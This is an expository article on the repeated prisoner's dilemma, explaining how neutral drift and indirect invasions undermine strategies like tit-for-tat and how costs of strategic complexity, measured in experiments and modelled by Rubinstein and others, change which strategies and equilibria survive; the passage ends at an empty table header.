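# The cost of strategic complexity in repeated games and its effect on which strategies survive evolution

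## Repeated games and populations that evolve

In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, so each can react to what the other did earlier. Biologists and economists use such games to study why anyone would make a sacrifice to help an unrelated partner who may give nothing back. One answer is direct reciprocity, in which players help now so that their partner will help them later. Reciprocity works only if players treat helpful and unhelpful partners differently, which requires some memory of earlier rounds. A player who always makes the same move needs no memory. If memory has even a small cost, that player has an edge, and in a population where successful strategies multiply, a small edge can decide which strategies last.

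### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets the highest payoff, T. Two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets the lowest payoff, S. Since T > R and P > S, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. But since R > P, two players who both defect end up worse off than two who both cooperate.

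The simplest version is the donation game, in which cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, with b greater than c. With the standard values b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1.

If both players know which round is the last, repetition does not help them cooperate. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so both defect there. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the final one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Theorists therefore leave the end uncertain. After each round, another follows with continuation probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or ten when δ = 0.9. Multiplying a player's expected total payoff by 1 − δ gives a payoff per round, which makes long and short games comparable. The first round then has weight 1 − δ, the second δ(1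 − δ), and each later round δ times the weight of the one before. When δ = 1 the game never ends, players earn their long-run average, and the opening rounds do not affect the payoff.

A strategy for the repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play. Always defect (ALLD) and always cooperate (ALLC) ignore the history. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, with 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second. TFT won both, although the entrants to the second knew the results of the first.

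For δ = 0.9, the payoffs per round to the player named on the left are:

| | against ALLD | against TFT | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| TFT | −0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| ALLC | −1 | 2 | 2 |

ALLD gets 0.3 against TFT because it exploits TFT only in the first round, for 3 points at a weight of 0.1, and both defect after that. A TFT player gets 2 against another TFT player, so a player in a group of TFT players gains nothing by defecting as long as δ is at least c/b, which is one third here.

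### Strategies as machines

A finite automaton, or machine, is a compact way to write down a strategy. It has a list of states, including a starting state. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines the next state.

ALLC and ALLD each need only one state, since ALLC always cooperates and ALLD always defects. TFT needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Two other strategies common in this literature also need two states. Grim cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S).

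TFT, WSLS and Grim all start in the cooperating state, stay there while the partner cooperates, and move to the defecting state when the partner defects. They differ in when they return to cooperation. TFT returns once the partner cooperates. WSLS returns after the partner defects, because it counts mutual defection as a loss, and keeps defecting if the partner cooperates, because it counts that as a win. Grim never returns to cooperation.

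Against ALLD, TFT and Grim lose one round and then defect for good, whereas WSLS alternates between cooperating and defecting. In the infinitely repeated game, WSLS therefore averages −0.5 per round and ALLD averages 1.5.

Modeling strategies as machines is less restrictive than it looks, because a machine with enough states can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes, as García and van Veelen (2018) note in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Machines also make payoffs easy to compute. A machine with n states and one with m states have only n × m joint states, so their play eventually loops, and the payoff in the infinitely repeated game is the average over that loop.

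When two TFT players meet and neither makes a mistake, both stay in the cooperating state forever. They never use the defecting state, which remains a threat that neither has to carry out. Grim and WSLS also have an unused defecting state.

### Selection in large and small populations

Evolutionary models do not assume that players reason. Each individual has a strategy, and strategies that earn more leave more copies, through offspring or imitation.

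For a very large population the usual model is the replicator equation. If a strategy has share x of the population and fitness f (its average payoff against the current mix), and φ is the average fitness of everybody, then

dx/dt = x (f − φ).

Strategies that do better than average become more common, and the rest decline. In a population of 50 per cent ALLD, 30 per cent TFT and 20 per cent ALLC, with the payoffs in the table, ALLD earns 0.69, TFT 0.95 and ALLC 0.50, and the average is 0.73. So TFT grows, ALLD declines slightly, and ALLC declines quickly.

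That equation leaves out chance, which in a finite population soon changes the shares of even two strategies with the same payoff. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, use a standard model that includes chance, the Moran process. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, which is a fixed baseline plus its payoff from the game. Its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. With a small probability μ, the mutation rate, the offspring takes up a different strategy from its parent's. When the baseline is large relative to the payoffs, the game has little effect on who reproduces, and theorists call this weak selection.

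The central quantity in such a model is the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over the whole population. Suppose there are N individuals, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the mutant's fitness when one, two or more individuals play its strategy, and g₁, g₂ and so on the fitness of the original strategy at the same moments. Then the fixation probability is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂)…(g_k/f_k)), with k running from 1 to N − 1.

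If the two strategies always do equally well, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N. Selection favours a mutant's takeover if its fixation probability is above this benchmark and opposes it if the probability is below. Fixation probabilities are often close to 1/N. In a model with occasional errors and 100 players, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a lone TFT player among defectors a fixation probability of 0.013, compared with the neutral 0.01.

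### What counts as stable

Π(A, B) is the payoff of strategy A against strategy B. A is a Nash equilibrium if no B does better against A than A does against itself, that is, if Π(A, A) ≥ Π(B, A) for every B. This condition does not determine what happens when some B does equally well against A, and evolutionary game theorists have two ways of handling that case.

A strategy A is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy B, either Π(A, A) > Π(B, A), or the two are equal and Π(A, B) > Π(B, B). Once A is common, any rare mutant does strictly worse. A is neutrally stable if the last inequality may also be an equality, in which case a rare mutant may tie with A but never beat it. A mutant that ties with A in both comparisons is called a neutral mutant, and selection neither favors nor removes it.

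The invasion barrier is the share of the population that a mutant must exceed before it starts to gain. When TFT players make up a share ε of a population of ALLD players and δ = 0.9, a TFT player earns 2ε − 0.1(1 − ε) and an ALLD player earns 0.3ε. The two are equal at ε = 1/18, about 5.6 per cent. Below that, TFT players meet each other too rarely to make up for their first-round losses to ALLD. The general formula is (1 − δ)c / (δ(b − c)), so the barrier shrinks as games get longer, to about half a per cent at δ = 0.99 and zero at δ = 1. A barrier is uniform if one positive share keeps out every possible mutant. This is a much stronger property than having a separate positive barrier against each mutant, because there are infinitely many possible mutants.

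### How always-cooperate undermines tit-for-tat

The rows for TFT and ALLC in the table differ only against ALLD. In a population without ALLD, both strategies cooperate in every round and everyone earns 2, whatever the mix. ALLC is a neutral mutant of TFT because it is TFT with the state that goes unused here removed.

Every mixture of TFT and ALLC is a resting point of the replicator equation. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) draw these mixtures as a line of neutral points along one side of a triangle, and remark that arbitrarily small additions to the equations should break the line. In a finite population, the mix drifts randomly along the line.

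The wandering matters because only TFT players punish. If ALLC has reached a share z, a rare ALLD player earns 3z + 0.3(1 − z), while everybody else earns 2. Defectors therefore gain once z passes 17/27, about 63 per cent. In general, the threshold is 1 − c/(δb).

Defectors don't necessarily win, though. Under the replicator equation, as long as any ALLD players remain, TFT's share grows whenever it is above 1/18, the same threshold as before, and shrinks whenever it is below, no matter how many ALLC players there are. Suppose drift has brought the population to 70 per cent ALLC and 30 per cent TFT, and a few defectors arrive. They climb to about 4 per cent while ALLC shrinks and TFT grows, then die off because there are too few ALLC players left to exploit, leaving ALLC at about 54 per cent. ALLD takes over completely only if ALLC starts above 17/18, roughly 94 per cent.

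In a finite population with rare mutation, drift regularly replaces TFT with ALLC, which would not happen in an infinite population. A single ALLC mutant among TFT players is neutral, so its probability of fixation is 1/N. About Nμ such mutants appear per generation, so neutral takeovers happen at a rate of about μ per generation, regardless of population size. Once everybody plays ALLC, the next ALLD mutant earns 3 while the others earn 2, and no TFT players are left to stop it.

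Van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, develops the general idea of an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant spreads by chance and lets in a third strategy that the original would have kept out. A strategy is robust against indirect invasions if none of its neutral mutants can let in such a strategy. Some neutrally stable strategies are therefore much safer than others.

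Defection has the same weakness. García and van Veelen's example starts from a population of ALLD. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. Among defectors it always defects and earns 0 like everyone else, so its share can grow by drift. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its partner from then on loses 0.19 per round against ALLD at δ = 0.9, so it can't invade a population of ALLD alone. But when it meets suspicious tit-for-tat, the pair cooperate from the second round onward and it earns 1.7 per round. It can therefore invade once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 10 per cent of the population.

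### No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

None of this is unique to TFT. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out the gap in the argument for TFT in a short 1984 comment. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, used the result to dispute Axelrod's claim that reciprocal cooperation is evolutionarily stable.

The reason an ESS cannot exist is easiest to see for a pure strategy, one with no randomising. A pure strategy played against itself always produces the same sequence of moves, so most of the histories it has a plan for never occur. Changing the plan for one of those histories gives a different strategy that behaves identically in the population. This new strategy is a neutral mutant, and an ESS cannot have neutral mutants.

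A mutant that behaves just like the original strategy matters because it can make an indirect invasion possible, in which the mutant spreads by drift and creates an advantage for a second mutant. García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that every equilibrium can be invaded this way if the continuation probability is large enough.

This stronger result depends on how long the game lasts. For a population to leave ALLD, some mutant has to cooperate first. With b = 3 and c = 1, that mutant loses 1 and then gains at most 3 in every later round, so cooperating first can be profitable only if δ is above one quarter. Below that, ALLD still has neutral mutants, but they do not allow cooperation to invade.

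The other main condition is that nobody makes mistakes. If players sometimes defect when they meant to cooperate, or the reverse, every history occurs now and then, so a strategy's plan for even an unlikely history affects its payoff. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be an ESS, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. ALLD meets this condition, because defecting is always the best response to a partner who will defect regardless.

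When players occasionally make mistakes, one slip sets two TFT players retaliating in turn, and in the infinitely repeated game even rare errors cut their average payoff from 2 to 1. ALLC does not retaliate, so it does strictly better among TFT players than TFT does. A mistake between two WSLS players leads to only one round of mutual defection before both return to cooperating. WSLS also exploits ALLC, because after one accidental defection it earns more and keeps defecting. ALLC can therefore no longer spread among WSLS players by neutral drift.

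García and van Veelen (2018) simulated how a population evolves when players make no mistakes and no strategy is safe from invasion. In every generation, randomly matched pairs played the repeated game, and each member of the next generation copied someone from the last with a probability proportional to payoff. Mutation could add a state to a machine, delete one, change the move in a state, or redirect a transition, with no upper limit on the number of states. The payoffs were those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each payoff, and δ was 0.75, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

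With 512 or 1,024 individuals and a mutation rate of one in ten thousand, the population swung repeatedly between cooperation and defection. Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria and left them mostly through indirect invasions. In earlier work by the same authors, such invasions made up more than 80 per cent of the transitions out of equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent at 1,000. The exact share depends somewhat on the counting rule, which places a population at a strategy when at least 90 per cent of its members use it, but the pattern fits the theorem closely.

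García and van Veelen conclude that cleverness hardly matters for the cycling. However sophisticated a strategy is, some sequence of mutants will topple it, and they think the way new strategies arise has more influence on how much cooperation there is. But in their model cleverness is free. A machine with twenty states has the same fitness as a machine with one, if the two earn the same payoffs. (They did set the odds of adding and deleting states so that machines would stop growing, but only to keep the simulations fast.)

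ALLC is exactly neutral among TFT players only because complexity is free. TFT has a second state that is never used when everyone plays TFT, and ALLC does without it. Van Veelen and García (2012) observe in *In and out of Equilibrium II* that any charge on states, however small, makes ALLC do strictly better. Suspicious tit-for-tat, through which a population can leave defection, would also be charged for two states, while ALLD would be charged for only one.

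## What makes a strategy complex, and why that costs something

Justifying even a small penalty for additional states requires a definition of what makes TFT more complex than ALLC, and evidence that the added complexity leaves its user worse off.

### Running a rule and finding it

Complexity can make it hard to work out which strategy is best, and hard to follow that strategy round after round. One task can be hard while the other is easy. For example, a person may need a good teacher to see why win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) does well against copies of itself, but can then play it from a one-line instruction.

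*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) models the effort of following a strategy but not the effort of finding one. Each state in a player's machine slightly reduces that player's payoff in every round, whether or not play ever reaches that state. Evolutionary models also leave out the effort of finding a strategy, because their players inherit or copy one.

Rubinstein's complexity cost counts every state in a strategy, including those the player never visits. A TFT player matched with another can therefore lower its cost by dropping the unused defecting state, which is why Rubinstein finds no equilibrium in which both players cooperate in every round. He compared the loss of such unused threats to the way organisations and human abilities decay when nobody uses them regularly. If the cost counted only visited states, two TFT players would incur the same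 cost as two ALLC players, and ALLC would again be a neutral mutant.

Finding a better strategy also takes effort, and an experiment at Purdue University charged some players for it. Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, had students write if-then rules that chose their moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Games lasted 50 rounds on average, and everyone could rewrite their rules for free before each game. During a game, one group could still edit for free, while the other paid 250 points each time they opened their rules, five times the highest payoff in a single round. The analysis covers the 74 of 138 students who had answered every question about the software correctly.

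In the sixth to tenth games, students who could edit their rules for free cooperated 57 per cent of the time, and those who had to pay cooperated 27 per cent of the time. The fee discouraged experimenting but did not lead to simpler strategies. Students opened their rules 2.4 times per game when that was free and 0.2 times when it was not, yet both groups wrote the same number of rules, based on equally long histories of play. Only the students who edited for free learned to cooperate more as the games went by. In an evolutionary model, this fee most closely corresponds to a slower supply of new strategies, not a charge on states.

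### States, transitions and rounds of memory

The usual measure of complexity is the number of states in the smallest machine that plays the strategy. A strategy that responds to a defection by defecting for three rounds and then cooperating again needs four states, one for cooperating and one for each round of punishment. Rubinstein used this measure and called it "very naive".

In 1988 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and William Stanford defined a strategy's complexity without referring to machines. What a strategy prescribes after any given history of play is itself a strategy, and the original strategy's complexity is the number of different strategies that arise this way across all histories. After the partner cooperates, a TFT player continues as if starting TFT afresh. After the partner defects, the player continues with suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection. No history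 leads to a third strategy, so TFT has a complexity of two.

This number always equals the number of states in the smallest machine that can play the strategy, so counting states measures the strategy's behaviour and not one particular way of writing it down. The number can be infinite even for a strategy that a child could play with a tally sheet, such as cooperating as long as the partner has cooperated at least as often as it has defected. A partner with ten more cooperations than defections can defect ten times in a row without losing the player's cooperation, and a partner with eleven more can defect eleven times, so every possible lead needs its own state.

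Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proposed in 1990 that transitions, the arrows between states, also matter, because each additional arrow is one more thing for the player to watch for. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, follows them in counting the arrows in excess of the number of states. When the partner has only two possible moves, that excess equals the number of states in which the partner's move affects which state comes next. TFT and WSLS score two, since the player must watch the partner in both states. Grim scores one, because a Grim player who has begun to defect no longer needs to watch the partner. The strategy with three rounds of punishment also scores one, even though it has twice as many states as TFT, since the player ignores the partner while punishing.

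Counting rounds of memory ranks strategies in yet another order. A strategy that looks back one round can be written as a list of four moves, one for each possible outcome of that round: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the player defected, or both defected. With 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, TFT is 1, 0, 1, 0, WSLS is 1, 0, 0, 1, and Grim is 1, 0, 0, 0. TFT depends only on the partner's last move, so *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* classes it as a strategy with half a round of memory. Grim and WSLS also use the player's own last move. For a Grim player, that move may be the only remaining sign that the partner defected a hundred rounds earlier.

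One strategy cooperates in the first round and then forever repeats whatever the partner did in that round. Its machine has only three states, a starting state and one for each of the partner's two possible first moves, and the player watches the partner exactly once. But no fixed-length record of the partner's recent moves is enough to play this strategy, because the first move eventually drops off the record. From the third round on, the player could instead repeat its own last move, much as a Grim player does, but then a single slip would change its behaviour for good.

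| Strategy | States | States in which the partner's move matters | What the player must recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC, ALLD | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| TFT | 2 | 2 | the partner's last move |
| WSLS | 2 | 2 | both players' last moves |
| Grim | 2 | 1 | both players' last moves |
| Punish for three rounds | 4 | 1 | the last three rounds |
| Repeat the partner's first move | 3 | 1 | the first round, however long ago |

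The first two columns of numbers and the column on memory measure what a player has to keep ready, and by all three measures TFT is more complex than ALLC and ALLD. A model could instead impose a cost each time a player changes state, and the economist Teck-Hua Ho has simulated evolving machines under different kinds of complexity cost. A TFT player among cooperators never changes state, so if only switching were costly, ALLC would still be a neutral mutant of TFT and drift would continue as before.

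### What learning and memory cost an animal

Biologists make a similar distinction between the constitutive and operating costs of learning. The constitutive cost is that of growing and feeding the brain tissue that makes learning possible, and an animal bears it whether or not it ever learns anything. The operating cost arises only when the animal learns something or stores a memory. Rubinstein's cost for each state works like a constitutive cost, so evidence of constitutive costs is what we need to justify counting a state that is never used.

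Fruit flies show signs of both costs. In 2003 the biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported that flies they had bred for better learning competed less well as larvae. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reported that young flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40 per cent less well than ordinary young flies, though the difference disappeared with age.

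Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, proposed isolating the operating cost by comparing flies of the same genotype, only some of which have to use their learning ability repeatedly. Any loss of fitness must then come from the learning itself. In another experiment, they trained flies to form long-term memories and then took away their food and water. Flies that had just formed these memories coped much worse, according to the research news site Alzforum.

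The neuroscientists Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat found that starving flies stop forming lasting memories. When they forced the relevant neurons to fire, the flies could remember again but died about a third sooner, according to National Geographic's *Starving flies must shut down memories or die*. This happened only to flies that learned to link a smell with a shock, and not to those exposed to smells alone or shocks alone. So memory can be harmful to use, but the amount of harm depends on how much food there is.

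Evidence from a parasitoid wasp is much weaker. *What are the costs of learning?* (2019) reports that wasps from lines selected for fast learning lived as long, grew as large and laid as many eggs as wasps from the control lines. The only sign of a constitutive cost was that the selected lines gradually lost their learning advantage once selection stopped, and lost it more slowly when selection was only weakened.

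These experiments all concern the general ability to learn and remember. Adding a second state to a strategy is a far smaller change than breeding a better learner, and an animal that can already remember one thing about a partner may need almost no extra resources to react to it. The experiments make it plausible that the cost is above zero, but they don't show how large it is for a particular strategy.

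It is unclear which measure of complexity suits animals best. Vallortigara (2020), in *Lessons from miniature brains*, argues from studies of invertebrates that basic cognition needs little neural machinery, and that bigger brains probably serve mainly to store more memories. If that is right, the length of a strategy's memory is a better guide to its costs for an animal than the number of states.

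### What people will pay to avoid a complicated rule

The best evidence suggests that the attention a strategy requires is a greater burden on people than the memory it requires. Oprea paid 275 people, mostly undergraduates, to follow rules for typing letters. The computer showed random letters one at a time, and the rule told the subject what to type next. One of the 14 rules was to type x until an a appeared, then type y until another a appeared, and then start over. Nobody was playing a game, but if x stands for cooperating, y for defecting and a for a partner's defection, this rule is WSLS. Two of the other rules translate to TFT and Grim in the same way.

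After trying every rule once, the subjects said how much they would need to be paid to follow each one again for ten runs of 20 letters, instead of typing the same letter throughout for $2. Typing one letter throughout is equivalent to playing ALLC or ALLD, so the experiment in effect measured what people would give up to play an unconditional strategy instead of a conditional one. On average they wanted an additional $1.00 each for TFT and WSLS, and $0.69 for Grim.

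Grim cost little because it has an absorbing state, which the player never leaves. Subjects who reached it could stop concentrating. But the random letters triggered Grim after two letters on average, so most subjects spent nearly the whole run typing a single letter. A Grim player whose partner keeps cooperating never reaches that state and has to stay alert throughout, so $0.69 probably understates what Grim costs among cooperators.

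Subjects asked for the same price to follow TFT and WSLS, as one would expect from strategies with equal numbers of states and transitions. But about 8 per cent of subjects made a mistake with TFT and 17 per cent with WSLS. A TFT player who loses track recovers at the next letter, because only the latest letter matters, whereas a WSLS player who misses one letter stays in the wrong state until another mistake happens to correct it. The higher error rate did not raise the price of WSLS, so the price measures subjects' dislike of following the rule and not their fear of getting it wrong.

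Across all the rules, each additional state raised the price by about $0.24 and each additional transition by about $0.12, so both of the measures that economists had proposed capture part of the cost. By these estimates, the strategy that punishes for three rounds would cost about $1.38 and TFT about $1.02. The three-round strategy demands less attention, but its two additional states add more to the cost than that saves.

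Memory seemed to matter little. Subjects who could see the whole history of letters on the screen asked for the same payment as those who saw only the latest letter. Subjects also asked for less to follow rules whose states merely count. Waiting for a letter to appear three times before switching takes a machine with four states, and subjects wanted $1.23 to do it. They wanted $1.73 for another rule with the same number of states and transitions but a different instruction in each state. The difference is almost exactly what they asked for two additional states, so they may have kept a running count in their heads instead of tracking each state separately.

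Oprea also tested a four-state rule that behaves exactly like TFT because two of its states are redundant. The usual measures count only the states of the smallest equivalent machine, so they rate the rule as no more complex than TFT. Subjects nevertheless wanted $1.79 to follow it, more than for any other rule in the experiment. This is awkward for the theory, because subjects set their prices by the description they were given, not by the smallest machine that produces the behaviour.

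Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested whether people give up money to avoid keeping track of states. Their subjects chose repeatedly between two options. The option a subject tried first always paid 65 points. The other paid 0, 65 or 100, drawn once with equal chances and then fixed. The best plan is to try the second option at once and go back if it pays nothing. This plan takes four states if the player picks the first option at random, because they must remember both where they started and what they found, but only three if they always start with the same option.

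When subjects had to keep track of all this themselves, 35 per cent played optimally. When the screen displayed what each option had paid, 72 per cent did. The instructions were nearly identical, so the difference came from the difficulty of carrying out the plan, not of working it out. Subjects who played optimally also tended to use a plan with fewer states when they had to do the tracking. Among the optimal players who had understood the instructions best, 75 per cent used the three-state plan when they did the tracking, and 79 per cent used the four-state plan when the screen did it for them. A distracting second task doubled the time people took to decide but did not push them towards simpler plans, which suggests that general difficulty was not the reason for choosing fewer states.

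Evidence from the prisoner's dilemma also suggests that complexity is costly, but less directly. Jones (2014), in *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, made cooperative strategies more complex by changing the repeated game so that the cooperative or the defecting action depended on a changing state of the game. Subjects then cooperated less and used a simpler selfish strategy more often. But players may also have defected because they expected the complexity to discourage their partner from cooperating, so the drop in cooperation does not measure each player's own cost of complexity.

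*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes a trade-off that Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski found in the late 1990s between using a sophisticated strategy in the prisoner's dilemma and doing well in a second, unrelated task. It also cites experiments by Stevens and colleagues in which people misremembered what their partners had done, especially when they had to track several partners or rounds. A player who misremembers makes wrong moves, and the payoff lost depends on the partner's strategy, whereas a charge on states is the same against everyone.

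People in laboratory games mostly use simple strategies. Oprea points to a review of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments in which ALLC, ALLD, Grim, TFT and suspicious tit-for-tat make up more than three quarters of the strategies in most studies. He also estimates that these five are the least costly to use. But when nobody makes mistakes, a complex strategy often earns no more than TFT, so people have little reason to use one even if complexity has no cost. When experimenters randomly altered some of the players' moves, most subjects switched to strategies more complex than TFT.

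None of these experiments supports a cost that rises in proportion to the number of states. In Oprea's data, going from one state to two cost about a dollar for TFT and WSLS, with perhaps a quarter of that due to the added transitions. With the number of transitions held equal, the third state cost another $0.29 and the fourth $0.18. Among rules with an absorbing state, like Grim, the third and fourth states cost only about $0.10 each. Much of the total may be a fixed cost of having to pay attention at all.

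The price subjects put on complexity varied between people and changed with practice. Just under 10 per cent would pay nothing to avoid complexity, and those who did worse on cognitive tests wanted more money to follow complex rules. Among subjects who rarely made mistakes, practising a rule ten times lowered its price by $0.48, the equivalent of two states. Replacing the letters in the rule but keeping its structure reversed about half of that reduction.

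How the cost of complexity grows with the number of states hardly matters in a contest between TFT and ALLC or ALLD. These strategies differ by one state, so a single number, k, can represent the cost of that state. The growth does matter when a model assigns the same cost k to every state of a machine with five or ten states, because the later states may cost a player much less than the second. In both cases the size of k is a guess, since nobody has measured the cost of a state in the same units as the benefit and cost of cooperating.

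## Costs that matter only when payoffs are equal

A modeler can avoid guessing the size of the complexity cost k by making it smaller than any difference in payoffs. Players then care about the number of states only when choosing between machines that earn the same payoff. Theorists call this cost lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Even this smallest possible complexity cost eliminates most of the equilibria of the repeated game. In evolutionary models, the outcome also depends on which ties the cost breaks.

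### How the threat disappears

In Rubinstein's 1986 model, two players each choose a machine to play the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with standard donation game payoffs. Each player prefers the machine that earns the higher average payoff and, when the averages are equal, the one with fewer states.

If states had no cost, the players could sustain any repeating schedule of moves that gives each of them an average payoff of at least 0, with each player defecting forever if the other departed from it. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. The simplest schedule is to cooperate in every round, which earns each player 2.

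With a tie-breaking cost, two TFT players cannot sustain mutual cooperation, because each does better by dropping the unused defecting state. Once one player drops it, the other can earn 3 with ALLD because its partner never retaliates. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, tells this as a circular story. Two players begin with ALLC, one switches to ALLD, both adopt Grim for protection, and eventually one notices that the punishing state is idle and drops it.

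Players can thus keep a punishment only if the state that carries it out is also used in normal play. If both players cooperate in every round, they never use a defecting state.

Rubinstein's 1986 definition of a solution was stricter than ordinary equilibrium because it required each machine to remain the best choice after every round, so players would also drop a state that they used at the start and never needed again. In a solution, play cycles and every state in both machines keeps recurring.

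Rubinstein proved that in such a loop the players always change their moves at the same time. Suppose player 1 cooperates in round 5 and defects in round 6, while player 2 defects in both. Player 2's state for round 6 only serves to count rounds. Player 2 can drop it by staying in the state for round 5 until player 1's move changes, which he describes as a "free" service from one player to the other. A loop can therefore mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or mix rounds in which player 1 exploits player 2 with rounds in which player 2 exploits player 1, but it can't combine the two kinds.

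Loops that include mutual cooperation also fail. Two machines that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection average 1 per round. A player who defects in a cooperative round earns 3 instead of 2, and the partner's machine then has only two possible next states. If it moves to the defecting state, as it would have anyway, the defector gains 1 and loses nothing later. If it stays in the cooperating state, the defector can defect again and earn another 3.

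Longer loops have the same problem. The partner's machine can punish only by jumping to another point in the loop, and the jump lowers the player's payoff only if it skips a stretch that pays more than the loop's average. Each cooperative round would need such a stretch after it, ending in another cooperative round. Followed one after another, these stretches eventually return to an earlier point, having covered the loop a whole number of times, so they can't all pay more than the average.

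The only solutions left are permanent mutual defection and taking turns. In the simplest form of turn-taking, each player has two states, Give and Take. A player in Give cooperates and then moves to Take. A player in Take defects, and moves to Give only after the partner has cooperated. If one starts in Give and the other in Take, each alternates between earning 3 and −1, for an average of 1. The threat to stay in Take if the partner doesn't cooperate needs no additional state, because both players already use Take every other round. In every turn-taking solution, the two players' averages add up to 2, half the total for two TFT players.

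### Cooperation after a show of strength

*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) uses the ordinary definition of equilibrium, under which players choose a machine once and keep it. A state that they use only at the start is then worth having, so full cooperation is possible, provided that the players carry out their threat once before they begin to cooperate.

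The standard example is a two-state machine called TAT-FOR-TIT, which has the same states and transitions as win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) but starts in the defecting state. It defects until the partner also defects, then cooperates until the partner defects again, when it goes back to defecting.

Two TAT-FOR-TIT players defect once and then cooperate forever. The first round doesn't affect the average over infinitely many rounds, so each earns 2. A player who later defects earns 3 in that round, but must then defect again while the partner also defects, earning 0, to bring the partner back to cooperation. Those two rounds average 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. Neither player can switch to a one-state machine without earning less, because against TAT-FOR-TIT ALLD earns only 1.5 and ALLC earns −1.

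WSLS is not an equilibrium here, because its defecting state is never used and ALLC earns the same payoff with one fewer state. Rubinstein calls TAT-FOR-TIT's defecting state "Showoff", because the players first prove that they can punish and then cooperate.

Rubinstein and Abreu found that all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff matrix, so in the prisoner's dilemma the loop mixes either mutual cooperation with mutual defection or the two kinds of exploitation. They also showed that players can always attain the payoffs on the main diagonal, where both earn the same amount between 0 and 2.

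An average payoff of 1 on that diagonal, which was impossible under the 1986 definition, now takes four states. The machine defects three times, cooperates, and then alternates between its third defecting state and its cooperating state. If the partner makes an unexpected move, the machine starts again. A player who defects in a cooperative round earns 3 and then nothing for three rounds, an average of 0.75 instead of 1. The long opening doesn't lower the players' average payoff in an endless game, and they can return to it as a punishment.

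Adding a complexity cost, however small, shrinks the possible pairs of average payoffs from a whole region of the plane to two crossing lines. Rubinstein and Abreu call this a "striking discontinuity".

Later work has shown that the result depends on its assumptions. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that the folk theorem holds again if memory is costly and players may choose their machines at random. *Bounded rationality, strategy simplification, and equilibrium* proposes a different definition, in which a player does not simplify a machine if doing so would give the partner a reason to deviate. A TFT player who thought that far ahead would keep the punishing state, because the partner would switch to ALLD without it. It is reasonable to expect such foresight of people, but it has no counterpart in evolution, where a mutant that lacks the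 punishing state has a slightly lower complexity cost.

### Two evolutionary tests

An equilibrium may still be easy for mutants to invade. The definition of an ESS compares a common machine A with a mutant B first by their payoffs against A and then, if those are equal, by their payoffs against B. With a tie-breaking cost, the number of states also matters, and two evolutionary tests differ in where they place it in this order of comparisons.

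| | Binmore and Samuelson | Volij |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | payoff against A | payoff against A |
| If that is a tie | payoff against B | number of states |
| If that is also a tie | number of states | payoff against B |

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, let A survive even if B ties with it in all three comparisons. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, requires A to win one of them. (Anyone who looks up the tests in van Veelen and García's 2012 paper should know that its definitions 4 and 6 have the inequality for size the wrong way round, as if additional states were an advantage. In both tests the smaller machine is the favoured one.)

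The average payoffs in the infinitely repeated game are:

| | against ALLD | against TFT | against TAT-FOR-TIT | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| TFT | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| TAT-FOR-TIT | −0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| ALLC | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The two tests agree only about TFT:

| Common strategy | Binmore and Samuelson | Volij |
|---|---|---|
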